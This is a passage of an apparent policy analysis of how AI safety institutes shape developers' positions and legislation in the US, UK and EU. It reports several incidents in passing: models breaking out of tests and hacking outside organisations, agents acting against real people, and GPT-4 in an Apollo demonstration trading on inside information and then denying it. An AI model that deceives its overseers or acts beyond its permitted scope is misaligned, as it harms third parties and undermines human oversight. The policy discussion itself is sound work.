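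Anthropic was also the only one of the three to use an institute's work as evidence. It wrote that its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had become better at helping with parts of biological weapons development, and that exercises with the US and UK institutes had validated its findings, though the footnote for those exercises refers to the launch of an earlier model. Anthropic had already argued for targeted regulation in 2024, so the institutes probably gave it better evidence for a view it already held and a way to raise the subject with a sceptical government. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* compares the submission to hiding a pill in peanut butter, because Anthropic presented its safety concerns in the language of national security.

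Meta spent most of its submission defending open models and warning against export controls on them, according to Platformer, which obtained the document. Microsoft's requests included laws against deepfake fraud and more public data for training, according to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want in the US AI*. Both companies belonged to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body that asked the government to keep investing in the science of AI safety and security. It is easy for a company to support an institute through a trade body, since nobody will ask that company to explain the details.

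Support therefore survived the change of government, but OpenAI and Google now tied it to a campaign against state laws. Anthropic later diverged further from them. When the administration published its plan in July 2025, Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* welcomed the promised safety testing but still called for transparency standards for AI development. This is some evidence that Anthropic did not want testing only as a substitute for other rules.

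### From voluntary testing to mandatory rules in 2026

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed their agreements with CAISI in May 2026. Axios notes that the announcement came a day after reports that the White House might require clearance for new models. The companies must have been negotiating for more than a day, but they may well have known about the plan before it was reported. xAI had not signed the 2024 letter, so its agreement was a clear change of conduct, and the threat of compulsion explains that change at least as well as anything CAISI had found.

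In June 2026, a day after Trump signed his executive order on AI security, OpenAI published *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI*, which would make CAISI the government's main institution for frontier AI safety. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, lists the blueprint's terms in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. A strengthened CAISI would enforce duties modelled on laws in California, New York and Illinois, including independent audits, incident reports and whistleblower protection. In exchange, Congress would override state laws on frontier safety.

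OpenAI was still offering a trade, but on better terms for the public than in 2025. Companies would now have legal duties, and the blueprint ruled out blanket protection from liability. The main change in the meantime was that states had passed laws, as in the example of the company that saves 3 units.

Google also moved towards binding rules that month, but it wanted a different body to write them. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a frontier AI regulatory organisation, or FARO, which developers would fund and a federal department would oversee. The FARO would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body, supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission, that writes and enforces rules for American brokers. Industry representatives would sit on the FARO's board beside independent directors. Before releasing a substantially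 new model, a developer would confirm to the FARO that it had followed its own published safety framework. Outside auditors would check developers' compliance with their frameworks once a year.

Such a body could pay market salaries, which would solve one of CAISI's worst problems. But the audits would at first examine only whether a company had followed its own procedures, and the reports would be confidential. Google says the FARO would not replace early government access to models with advanced cyber capabilities. Google's plan doesn't give CAISI a role, so a government that adopted it would have to decide whether its own institute tests models, checks the auditors or gradually hands the work over.

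OpenAI changed its position again within eight weeks that summer. It still preferred federal assessments, but it no longer wanted states to wait for them. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (15 July), Lehane (2026) warned against "mission creep" by states and wanted federal legislation to consider what central role CAISI should have in testing. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (9 September), Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national rules based on what models can do. He also endorsed four California bills, one of which creates a process for approving independent organisations to assess AI risks.

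On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committing Anthropic to host embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a developer. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match this. Embedded evaluators could see problems much earlier than an institute that receives a nearly finished model. But the pledges don't guarantee AISI or CAISI any access, because a private firm could do the job. Either company can also withdraw its pledge.

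On 29 September Trump and six companies signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit reported that it is voluntary and legally unenforceable. OpenAI signed it less than three weeks after arguing that voluntary commitments were not enough. These positions can be consistent, since a company can want a law and sign a voluntary accord in the meantime. But officials who opposed a law could now point to the accord.

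| Company | Signed the October 2024 letter | Testing agreement with the US institute | Signed the September 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | August 2024 | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | August 2024 | Yes |
| Google | Yes | May 2026 | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | May 2026 | Not among the six |
| xAI | No | May 2026 | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | None announced | Yes |

The chipmaker Nvidia was the accord's sixth signatory. Microsoft's absence is hard to interpret without knowing whether the White House invited it. Meta has held back from testing more than other developers. It asked Congress to give the institute a firm legal basis but has not announced an agreement to let the institute test its own models.

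### Why OpenAI changed its position

Anthropic and OpenAI have worked with the institutes longest and now support some of the strictest rules, which is consistent with the institutes having persuaded them. But Anthropic already favoured oversight when it signed its agreement, so its views may have led to the testing rather than resulted from it. OpenAI is the better case for examining whether the institutes persuade developers, because its position changed so much between 2025 and 2026.

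In September Lehane gave three reasons for the change: the capabilities of GPT-6 Astra, early evidence that AI was speeding up AI research, and an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, who had called for "extreme caution". He wrote that OpenAI had reconsidered some of the California bills because of a recent jump in capabilities. He did not mention CAISI or AISI.

Lehane could easily have cited AISI in his argument. Six days earlier, OpenAI had published AISI's finding on Astra's simulated attacks, which is a good reason to want mandatory monitoring. Lehane may have left the finding out because it was embarrassing, or because it had not influenced him. The argument also no longer mentions CAISI, which was prominent in July. CAISI had since lost its director and some of its standing in Washington, so OpenAI may have thought it a less useful ally.

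Lehane also did not name the July attack on Hugging Face, but he supported a duty to notify any organisation whose protected systems a model breaks into and materially accesses, alters or destroys during development. The company's own incidents probably influenced that position. A Reuters report in The Business Times, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, adds that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German website in the spring and that the company had known for weeks without disclosing it. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors might welcome one predictable set of rules, particularly after the White House had interfered with the launch of GPT-5.6 before there was a settled procedure. In July Lehane had complained that the government was testing models before it had finished its framework.

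NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* calls the September statement a reversal and notes that it brought OpenAI closer to Anthropic, its main rival. OpenAI had previously lobbied against some of the bills it now endorsed. The endorsements were a smaller concession than they might seem, because all four bills had already passed the legislature. According to The Business Times, the governor signed two of them on the day OpenAI announced its support.

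NDTV also reports that critics close to the White House accuse the leading companies of wanting rules that protect their dominance and raise costs for smaller competitors. OpenAI's proposal would exempt start-ups and developers far from the frontier, which makes the accusation less convincing. The accusation could still prove right if Congress set the threshold too low, or if a small company had to meet the full requirements as soon as it reached the frontier.

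OpenAI's own incidents, the new state laws and Astra's capabilities could together explain its change without an institute, so the change doesn't show that institutes influenced the company. Institutes may have influenced it indirectly, by developing the tests that let OpenAI and its critics discuss dangerous capabilities in specific terms. OpenAI has not credited them with this, and only people inside the company could show that it happened.

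### Using a federal institute to override state law

Some tests of advanced models need classified information, which a federal institute can get and a state agency usually can't. Lehane concluded from this in July that states should not run highly technical reviews or in effect make national security decisions for the whole country. He hoped that CAISI would help prevent harm, so that the country would rely less on holding companies accountable afterwards. He also argued that if many states wrote different rules, developers would spend money on paperwork that they could otherwise spend on safety.

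These points support giving the difficult tests to a federal institute, but they don't show that Congress should cancel a state's other rules. A state does not need secret information to require a company to publish its safety plan, report a serious incident or hire an auditor. OpenAI itself praised California, New York and Illinois for adopting such rules.

Exchanging state laws for federal testing is also riskier for the states than for the companies. Once Congress overrides a state law, the state cannot enforce it, but a president can still weaken the institute that was supposed to replace the law, as happened to CAISI in 2026. A state that had agreed to the exchange would have had no remedy.

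Supporters of both a strong institute and strong state laws could propose that Congress set a minimum standard and let states exceed it. Lau and colleagues cite a report that Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. The bill would also require disclosures and audits concerning recursive self-improvement. Companies would still have to follow more than one set of rules, but states could reduce that burden by copying one another's laws. Lehane recommends this as "reverse federalism", in which similar state laws gradually become a national standard that Congress can adopt.

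Others would accept a complete override of state laws if the federal rules were good enough. Mowshowitz thought OpenAI's blueprint might be the "Minimum Viable Deal", provided the details were right. Those details should include timing. Congress could let state laws lapse only after the institute has funding, staff and a legal duty to test, so that existing protections don't end before the federal ones are in place.

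An institute's managers have little control over how companies use its name in these debates, but legislators can limit the damage. The act establishing the institute can state that taking part in a voluntary test does not exempt a developer from any other law. Developers that wanted testing mainly to avoid regulation might then be less willing to take part, and the institute would have to offer them something else, such as expertise they lack.

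## How institutes affect ministers and legislators

A developer that dislikes state laws can point to federal testing as an alternative, and a minister who doesn't want to legislate can likewise point to the national institute. Critics therefore worry that institutes delay legislation. Supporters claim that institutes make legislation possible, because ministers can't regulate a technology until somebody in government can measure it.

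### What each claim predicts

| What to look at | If an institute makes legislation possible | If an institute delays legislation |
|---|---|---|
| A minister's answer to a question about a bill | Gives the institute's findings as a reason for new rules | Mentions the institute instead of a date |
| What follows an alarming test result | Ministers bring a bill forward | The institute gets more money and tasks, but no bill appears |
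| The text of new laws | Uses the institute's tests, definitions or staff | Relies on voluntary testing |
| Governments without an institute | Legislate later or not at all | Legislate sooner |

The last row is the easiest to check. EU negotiators agreed the AI Act in December 2023, before the Commission had set up the AI Office. South Korea's parliament passed its AI Basic Act about a month after the country's institute opened, and California passed a law on advanced AI in 2025 without an institute of its own. So a legislature can pass a law without an institute's help, though an institute might improve the law or help enforce it. These examples don't prove that institutes cause delay, because the EU and California may have been keener to regulate.

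Both claims could be true of one country. The same test result can convince an MP that a law is urgent and give a minister an example of government action to cite. Anyone who blames an institute for a delay also has to show that ministers would have acted sooner without it.

### The bill Labour promised

In May 2024 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee addressed AISI's difficulty getting access to models. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that the committee considered refusing early access a breach of the Bletchley agreement and asked the next government to identify any developers that had done so.

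Labour won the election that July after promising binding regulation in its manifesto. The King's Speech, which sets out a government's planned laws, was vaguer and said that ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* says that press reports then described a bill that would make the companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding and give AISI more independence from ministers.

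In their January 2025 response to the committee, ministers agreed that the UK needed AI-specific legislation and promised to consult on it shortly and to give AISI a statutory basis, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). The statutory basis was meant to strengthen AISI's voluntary work with developers, so AISI might still have been unable to require them to hand over a model.

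This episode somewhat supports the claim that an institute makes legislation possible. AISI's difficulties gave MPs a concrete problem to raise, and ministers replied by promising binding rules. But Labour had already made that promise before it took office, and the news that developers were withholding models had come from Politico.

The bill then stalled. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed it to stay in line with the Trump administration, and in June that they wanted a broader bill that also covered copyright and would take at least another year. That December, *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), published on the Labour-supporting website LabourList, blamed "competing priorities" for the lack of a bill. According to Parallel Parliament, when an MP asked for a timetable in January 2026, Narayan answered that the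 government does not speculate about legislation in future sessions.

### How ministers talk about AISI

Ministers have often mentioned AISI when asked about new rules. In April 2026 an MP asked about requiring independent safety assessments before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. Narayan replied that regulators should deal with most AI at the point of use, and said AISI's role was to build an evidence base for government decisions, according to Parallel Parliament. Under this approach a financial regulator, for example, supervises a bank's chatbot, but nobody gains authority over the company that trained the underlying model.

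In the Commons, Narayan also listed AISI first among three things the government was doing to make sure companies developed AI responsibly, followed by a private testing industry and regulation at the point of use. In July, a minister answered a House of Lords question about AI legislation by pointing to AISI and a planned bill to make regulation support economic growth. The minister said AISI gave the government the best understanding of what models can do (Westminster Brief).

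These answers are consistent with AISI helping ministers delay, but there are only a handful of them, and ministers rarely announce a bill in reply to a question. Some peers were not satisfied. In a June debate, one speaker called for AI principles to have a statutory footing and quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute's view that the government's approach was "chronically insufficient" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

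Ministers have used AISI's findings for purposes other than regulation. After AISI evaluated Anthropic's Mythos in April, Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said the work had attracted interest from other countries and that the UK would cooperate on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada (Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026)). In August AISI disclosed that agents in its own tests had acted against real people. Narayan told The Indian Express that finding and sharing such behaviour was "exactly what AISI was set up to do". He treated the incident as a sign that the existing arrangement worked, but he could as easily have used it to argue for a law, since developers had no general duty to report such behaviour.

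On 7 September ministers used AISI's cyber measurements in a written statement to Parliament (HCWS314), but they did not list a bill on advanced AI. By then AISI had found that the length of cyber task a model can complete was doubling faster than before, and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends. Such measurements help ministers by replacing a general worry with a number they can compare with last year's. But they don't show who should act, because faster progress in hacking is a reason both to defend hospitals better and to regulate developers, and the government has mostly chosen defence.

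### The measures of October 2026

In a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the minister Narayan (2026) made the case for building an institute before passing laws. He recalled that Parliament's early laws to protect children in mills had achieved little because the state couldn't enforce them. In 1833 the government created a factory inspectorate with just four inspectors. He concluded that a government needs institutions with deep expertise as well as new laws.

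The history supports him only in part. Parliament created the inspectors and let them enter the mills in the same act that limited children's working hours. AISI has the expertise but no comparable law to enforce, and it can't enter a company's offices without permission.

Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and told companies not to release a system if they could not control its risks. He also announced that three ministers would lead the use of advanced AI to find weaknesses in government systems. Two pilots had already found and fixed more than 1,000 of these weaknesses. He offered no new duties beyond the possible changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.

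Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute told ITPro, in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, that the government had announced no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on developers. The government was still considering incident reporting, which might apply to the victims of an attack, such as operators of essential services, rather than to AI companies.

The cyber bill already requires essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, according to 10 Downing Street. If an AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a hospital, for example, the hospital might have a day to report the attack, while the developer that lost control of the agent would have no duty under the bill. The hospital might also not know that an agent was responsible. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Infosecurity Magazine that reporting rules need to go with better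 monitoring of agents, because companies have been disclosing such breaches months after they happened.

### The call for an AI bill from the human rights committee

In September, a month before Narayan's speech, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a wide-ranging AI bill and a single AI regulator. According to its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, existing regulators can't test AI systems before release or stop a release that poses an unacceptable risk. The committee added that developers work with AISI voluntarily and that AISI has no statutory power.

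Ministers had told the committee that AISI was part of the country's protection. One said that the institute "complements the regulatory regimes we have" by studying models before release, and that its staff often speak to Ofcom, the communications regulator (UK Parliament). The committee accepted the institute but criticised the limits on what it could do.

The proposed bill would put heavier duties on riskier systems and ban a few uses, such as subliminal manipulation, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. Many of these concerns fall outside AISI's remit. The committee wanted people to know when an AI system had helped make a decision about them, and AISI no longer works on bias. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* illustrates the danger of systems that ignore instructions with OpenAI's July incident, which became public without AISI's involvement.

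The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, also introduced a bill that month, drafted by the campaigning nonprofit ControlAI, to ban artificial superintelligence. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill defines superintelligence partly by its capability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities. Someone would have to develop a test for that capability, and AISI would be an obvious candidate. But bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support.

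### "Guardrails for Growth"

In November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for Growth: Making AI Safe*, the most detailed parliamentary case for regulating developers so far. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament. It argues that safeguards would help the economy by making businesses, especially small ones, more confident about using AI. The Society for Computers & Law reports that the MPs used OECD productivity estimates to calculate that AI could make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years.

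Much of the committee's evidence came from the industry. Developers told MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but the hearings showed that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them. Former employees described commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and financial penalties that can discourage staff from raising concerns. The committee also heard that independent evaluators have no guaranteed access, and that some models can't be reliably recalled once people have copied them.

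The left column lists the ten gaps the committee identified. The right column assesses what AISI can do about each under its current mandate, and this assessment is not the committee's.

| Gap in UK safeguards | What AISI can do now |
|---|---|
| No definitions of unacceptable harm or risk thresholds | Advise ministers |
| No statutory power to access models | Ask developers for access |
| No independent verification of developers' safety claims | Check some claims, by agreement |
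| Weak controls on training, testing, internal use and containment | Publish guidance |
| No compulsory, independently scrutinised assessment before high-risk systems are deployed | Test some models before release |
| No compulsory reporting of incidents and near misses | Report its own, and receive others by agreement |
| No power to restrict or halt unsafe development or release | Warn the developer and ministers |
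| Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | Test open models, usually after release |
| Inadequate liability and routes to compensation | Very little |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Very little |

AISI can help with most of these problems but can't solve any of them alone. The committee took a similar view, praising AISI as an internationally recognised centre of expertise but noting that its work depends on developers' cooperation and on attracting talented staff.

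The MPs wanted ministers, who answer to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept, AISI to supply the technical evidence, and a new regulator to enforce the resulting requirements. They did not want to turn AISI into a regulator, which the *LabourList* article had proposed. The committee would keep these roles separate for the sake of accountability. It thinks companies and the public are entitled to know who sets the limits and on what evidence, how to challenge those limits, and who acts when a company breaks them.

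The government normally has two months to reply to a select committee, so a full reply is not due until January 2027. Burnham's announcements of 30 November were not encouraging for the committee, because he concentrated on an international agreement and his government's only legislative promise concerned the cyber bill. The committee had also asked for international negotiating objectives, but it insisted that work on an agreement must not delay safeguards at home.

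### Whether AISI delayed the British bill

The British record fits the claim about delay better than the claim that an institute makes legislation possible. Since January 2025 AISI has gained money, tasks and a place close to the prime minister, but it still has no statutory basis, and the binding rules have not appeared. Ministers have used its results to justify cyber defence and diplomacy. The people who use AISI to argue for a law are mostly committee members and campaigners, and they often cite its lack of powers rather than its findings.

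But AISI probably didn't cause most of the delay. The government's wish to stay close to Washington, its emphasis on growth, the dispute over copyright and a change of prime minister would all have slowed the bill even without AISI. The institute did make waiting easier to defend. Without it, a minister answering the April question would have had to admit that no civilian body was checking advanced models before release. That might have increased the pressure for a law, though it is unclear by how much.

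Waiting also had some benefits. A bill that only made the 2023 commitments binding might not have covered the incidents of 2026, many of which happened before a model's release. Ministers could still introduce a bill based on AISI's tests, which would show that the institute had helped to prepare good legislation. That claim will be harder to believe if the next King's Speech contains only another promise of legislation.

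### How evidence reaches a legislator

Legislators learn about an institute's work mainly through testimony, private briefings, published measurements, and demonstrations. A government has some control over each.

**Testimony** lets legislators ask follow-up questions in public, but officials can't always speak freely. Under guidance known as the Osmotherly Rules, British civil servants appear before select committees on behalf of their ministers and under their direction. An AISI director can describe a test result to MPs but can't easily tell them that voluntary testing has failed if the minister thinks otherwise. In the United States, the White House budget office reviews agencies' written testimony to Congress before officials deliver it. Developers' former employees don't face these constraints, which may be one reason the MPs behind *Guardrails for Growth* heard so much from them.

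Private briefings can cover material that an institute can't publish, but they depend on the institute finding time. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Liam Byrne (2026), who chairs the Commons committee, complained to AISI's director that the committee had asked for a meeting in July and received no confirmation for almost two months. The date AISI then offered fell during the party conference recess, when MPs would be away. Byrne described the meeting as central to the committee's inquiry into AI, business and the workforce. AISI was dealing with a serious incident in its own tests that summer, so it may not have been avoiding MPs, but the effect on the inquiry was the same. AISI did find time to brief the prime minister in November.

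**Published measurements** are available to every legislator at the same time, and critics can check them against later results. Ministers sometimes pass them on, and can choose how to introduce a report even when they can't alter it. In January 2025 Peter Kyle sent the chair of the science committee the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by independent experts with a secretariat based at AISI. His letter opened with the government's plan to use AI for economic growth (Kyle, 2025).

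**Demonstrations** are memorable, particularly for people without technical training. At the Bletchley summit, the testing company Apollo Research, working with the government's taskforce, showed OpenAI's GPT-4 acting as a stock trader in a simulation, where it used inside information and then denied it. Such a demonstration proves that a model can do something but not how often it does, so an institute should also give legislators the frequency.

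A halt to publication does the most damage because publication is the only way everyone can see an institute's findings. Some legislators may still get classified briefings, but they can't quote them in a debate or show them to voters. The absence of a warning also becomes hard to interpret. Before CAISI stopped publishing its assessments in June 2026, a member of Congress who saw no warning about a new American model might reasonably have been a little reassured. Afterward, that member couldn't tell whether CAISI had found nothing or something alarming.

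Filtering by ministers is less obvious, because some evidence still gets through. Burnham had AISI's letter published when it supported the plan he was announcing. Nobody has shown that he or his predecessor suppressed a finding, but MPs would have no way of knowing if they had. An institute can limit the problem by fixing publication dates in advance and sending its results to the relevant committees the day it publishes them. It can also brief those committees regularly, so inquiries don't have to wait for a reply to a letter.

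Legislators hear from the companies too, often through people who know government well. In the letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, objected that Matt Clifford had taken a global lobbying role with Anthropic while still chairing ARIA, a public body that funds research. Clifford had previously advised the prime minister on AI. If an institute is slow to answer Parliament, legislators will be able to hear from experienced advocates like him sooner.

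### SB 1047 and the later state laws

Politicians can use an institute as a reason to wait, as some did in the debate over California's SB 1047. The bill, which the state legislature passed in 2024, would have required the developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, undergo yearly audits and be able to shut a model down. Opponents argued that Congress and federal agencies should set the rules. Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote that methods for measuring the risks were still at a very early stage and that the bill relied on NIST guidance that did not yet exist.

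Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he wrote that any Californian approach had to rest on evidence and science, and mentioned that the US AI Safety Institute was developing guidance on national security risks. But his main objection was that the bill singled out models by size and cost, whether or not anyone used them for something dangerous. He also wrote that California might need its own law if Congress did nothing. He would probably have vetoed the bill even if the institute had not existed.

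Supporters of SB 1047 had also used the institute. Their bill would have required developers to consider the institute's guidance, giving a voluntary document some legal weight. They disagreed with Lofgren partly about timing. She thought legislators should wait for reliable tests before requiring them by law, while the supporters expected a legal duty to make companies develop and use such tests sooner.

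Lofgren had a point, because companies can't tell what a law requires if it makes them comply with guidance that hasn't been written. But a state that held off until federal standards were settled would still be waiting. In November 2026, more than two years after the veto, NIST was asking for comments on a draft about measuring how much a model helps an attacker.

California acted sooner. Newsom asked a group of academics for advice on regulating advanced AI, and they reported in June 2025. He signed SB 53 that September, a year after the veto. The evidence that informed the law came mainly from these academics rather than the federal institute. This suggests that expert advice helps legislators, but that a temporary panel can sometimes supply it.

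California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and explain how they incorporate national and international standards into it. They must also report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office, which can accept compliance with federal reporting rules instead if they are at least as strict as the state's. CAISI can influence companies under SB 53 by writing standards that they have to take into account, but a developer that refuses all of CAISI's tests can still comply. When the White House stopped CAISI's reports, California was therefore less affected than it might have been. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025.

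### What members of Congress cite

Members of Congress who want compulsory reviews of AI models have mostly turned to bodies other than CAISI. On 10 November 2026 Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act. It would make developers give the NSA access to certain models before release, along with information about their training and safety tests. The NSA would have 30 days to review a model, extendable by another 30, and the developer would generally have to follow its recommendations.

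MeriTalk reports that Gottheimer argued for the bill on national security grounds. He said voluntary testing couldn't replace government oversight, and that outside testing organisations lacked the capacity and security clearances. The public has seen few CAISI findings of weaknesses in American models, and none since June, so he had little of that kind to cite. The bill would have the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, write the regulations and the NSA do the reviews, so the department's new work might not go to CAISI.

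An earlier bill, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, followed the same pattern. It would require testing at the Department of Energy. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have gone further with a bill that would ban superintelligence and pause AI development more generally until the US has safety regulations, according to Mondaq.

CAISI's work may matter more for rules on Chinese models, which it has continued to test publicly. Another Gottheimer bill, the China FIREWALL Act, would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices. CAISI's 2025 findings on how easily attackers could hijack DeepSeek's agents would support the bill, although nobody has shown that the findings prompted it.

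Legislators are also creating their own sources of information. Lau and colleagues report that the new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus plans to use its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to find out what happened when an AI system malfunctions. That would be quicker than a formal inquiry. But a technical body that could publish its findings would do this better, because the caucus has no laboratory and some of its contacts will work for the company whose system failed.

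Neither claim fits the United States as a whole in 2026. CAISI no longer publishes enough evidence about American models to prepare the way for federal legislation, and it is too weak to justify going without it convincingly. The White House relies on its voluntary testing framework and its accord with the companies for that justification. The claim about delay fitted better in 2024, when opponents of SB 1047 could say that federal experts were already working on the problem. Even then, the institute was a minor reason for the veto.

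The Democratic majorities that take over in January could change this, because their committee chairs will be able to demand documents and testimony from the administration. If they obtain CAISI's unpublished assessments and use them to write a bill on compulsory testing, that will be a much better example of an institute making legislation possible than any in the UK so far.

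## Whether to add binding powers or give them to another body

Legislators who no longer trust voluntary testing disagree about who should hold binding powers. Gottheimer's bill would give them to the NSA, while *Guardrails for Growth*, a paper by MPs, calls for a regulator separate from AISI. Under either proposal, even if the institute's own powers stay the same, developers may tell it less if they expect another body to use its findings against them.

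| Design | Who tests the model | Who can compel the developer | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester without powers | The institute | Nobody, except under laws written for other purposes | AISI, CAISI |
| Tester that is also the regulator | The regulator | The same body | EU AI Office; the NSA under the American AI Security Act |
| Tester beside a separate regulator | The institute | A regulator or ministry | South Korea; the UK committee's proposal |
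| Licensed private auditors | Private firms | The state, which also licenses the auditors | Draft Great American AI Act; FRONTIER Act |

### The EU AI Office's powers

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes for any model that took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

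The Commission can respond to a suspected breach in four ways, which it would normally use in this order:

1. **Information request.** The Commission asks for documents and anything else it needs to check that the developer is complying.
2. **Evaluation.** If the answers are not enough, or it suspects a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint outside experts. It can demand access through an API or by other technical means, including the source code.
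3. **Market measures.** It can tell the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. **Fine.** It can fine a developer for breaking the rules, giving misleading answers, refusing access or ignoring a measure.

The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion:

0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million

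This is more than €15 million, so the maximum is €600 million. The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the €15 million limit applies and can be severe. For a company with a turnover of €100 million, it is 15% of a year's sales.

The larger company takes in €600 million in about 11 days. If it expected breaking a rule to put it several weeks ahead of a rival, it might decide the fine was worth paying. It would probably worry more about losing the European market, so the power to restrict a model may be the stronger deterrent.

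The power to evaluate gives the AI Office a legal right to the access that AISI must negotiate, but the Office also needs people and equipment to use that right. In September 2026 the Commission was still building its own secure test environments and discussing them with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), relaying a report by the German technology site Heise.

### What the AI Office has done so far

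The AI Office sent its first information requests in August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the office. Choosing companies that had avoided the talks gives others a reason to cooperate before they receive a formal request.

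The EU AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, in which their models hacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog post relaying Euronews, reports that the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, relaying Bloomberg, adds that the Commission asked whether the attacks had affected organisations in the EU. It says the Commission contacted the companies in October, so there may have been a second round of requests.

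Both companies replied. In December the Commission said it was still assessing their answers and had so far sent only information requests. It had not announced an evaluation, a market restriction or a fine under these rules, though Bloomberg's sources expected formal investigations to open that month or in January. Companies have so far answered the Commission's binding requests, but outsiders can't tell how candid the answers were.

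The Commission may also lack the authority to act on these incidents. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the act covers them. The models were being tested when they broke out, and the act exempts a lot of research and testing done before a product reaches the market. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. A government drafting a similar law can avoid this dispute by explicitly naming testing and internal use.

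The AI Office also faces American pressure, despite its binding powers. Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies, and Newsit reports that formal investigations could increase tensions. AISI lost early access to some models when the White House objected. In a similar dispute, the Commission could keep its legal right of access but might hesitate to use it.

### The NSA's deadline under the American AI Security Act

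Josh Gottheimer welcomed Trump's June executive order as a step in the right direction but complained that its voluntary approach "lacks real teeth" (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026)). His bill, the American AI Security Act, would have the NSA test models and, in effect, regulate them. The agency would review a model before its first release and after any substantial modification, looking for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

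If a developer submits a model on 1 March, the NSA has 30 days, until 31 March, to review it. It can extend the review once, by another 30 days, to 30 April. If it finishes and recommends changes, the developer generally has to make them before release. If it has not completed the required process by the deadline, the developer may release the model, according to MeriTalk.

This default protects developers from endless reviews and gives the NSA a reason to finish on time. But it lets even a dangerous model through when the agency is short of staff. If the NSA could complete four reviews in 60 days and six companies submitted models at once, two models could be released without a finished review. Companies would soon learn when the agency was busy and could time their submissions to match. Customers might also assume that the NSA had cleared a model when it had only run out of time. A safer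 default would allow release only to a limited group of customers until the review was complete.

The NSA has the security clearances and technical staff that Gottheimer thinks outside testers lack. But it also collects foreign intelligence, partly by exploiting weaknesses in software, so a developer could reasonably wonder whether the agency would report every weakness it found. It would keep many of its findings secret, so legislators would have a reviewer with real power but might know less about its conclusions than about AISI's.

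Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would instead have the Department of Energy run the tests and make them compulsory for developers above a set amount of computing power, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The department has relevant expertise because it runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, and it doesn't share the NSA's interest in keeping software flaws secret.

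### Licensed verifiers

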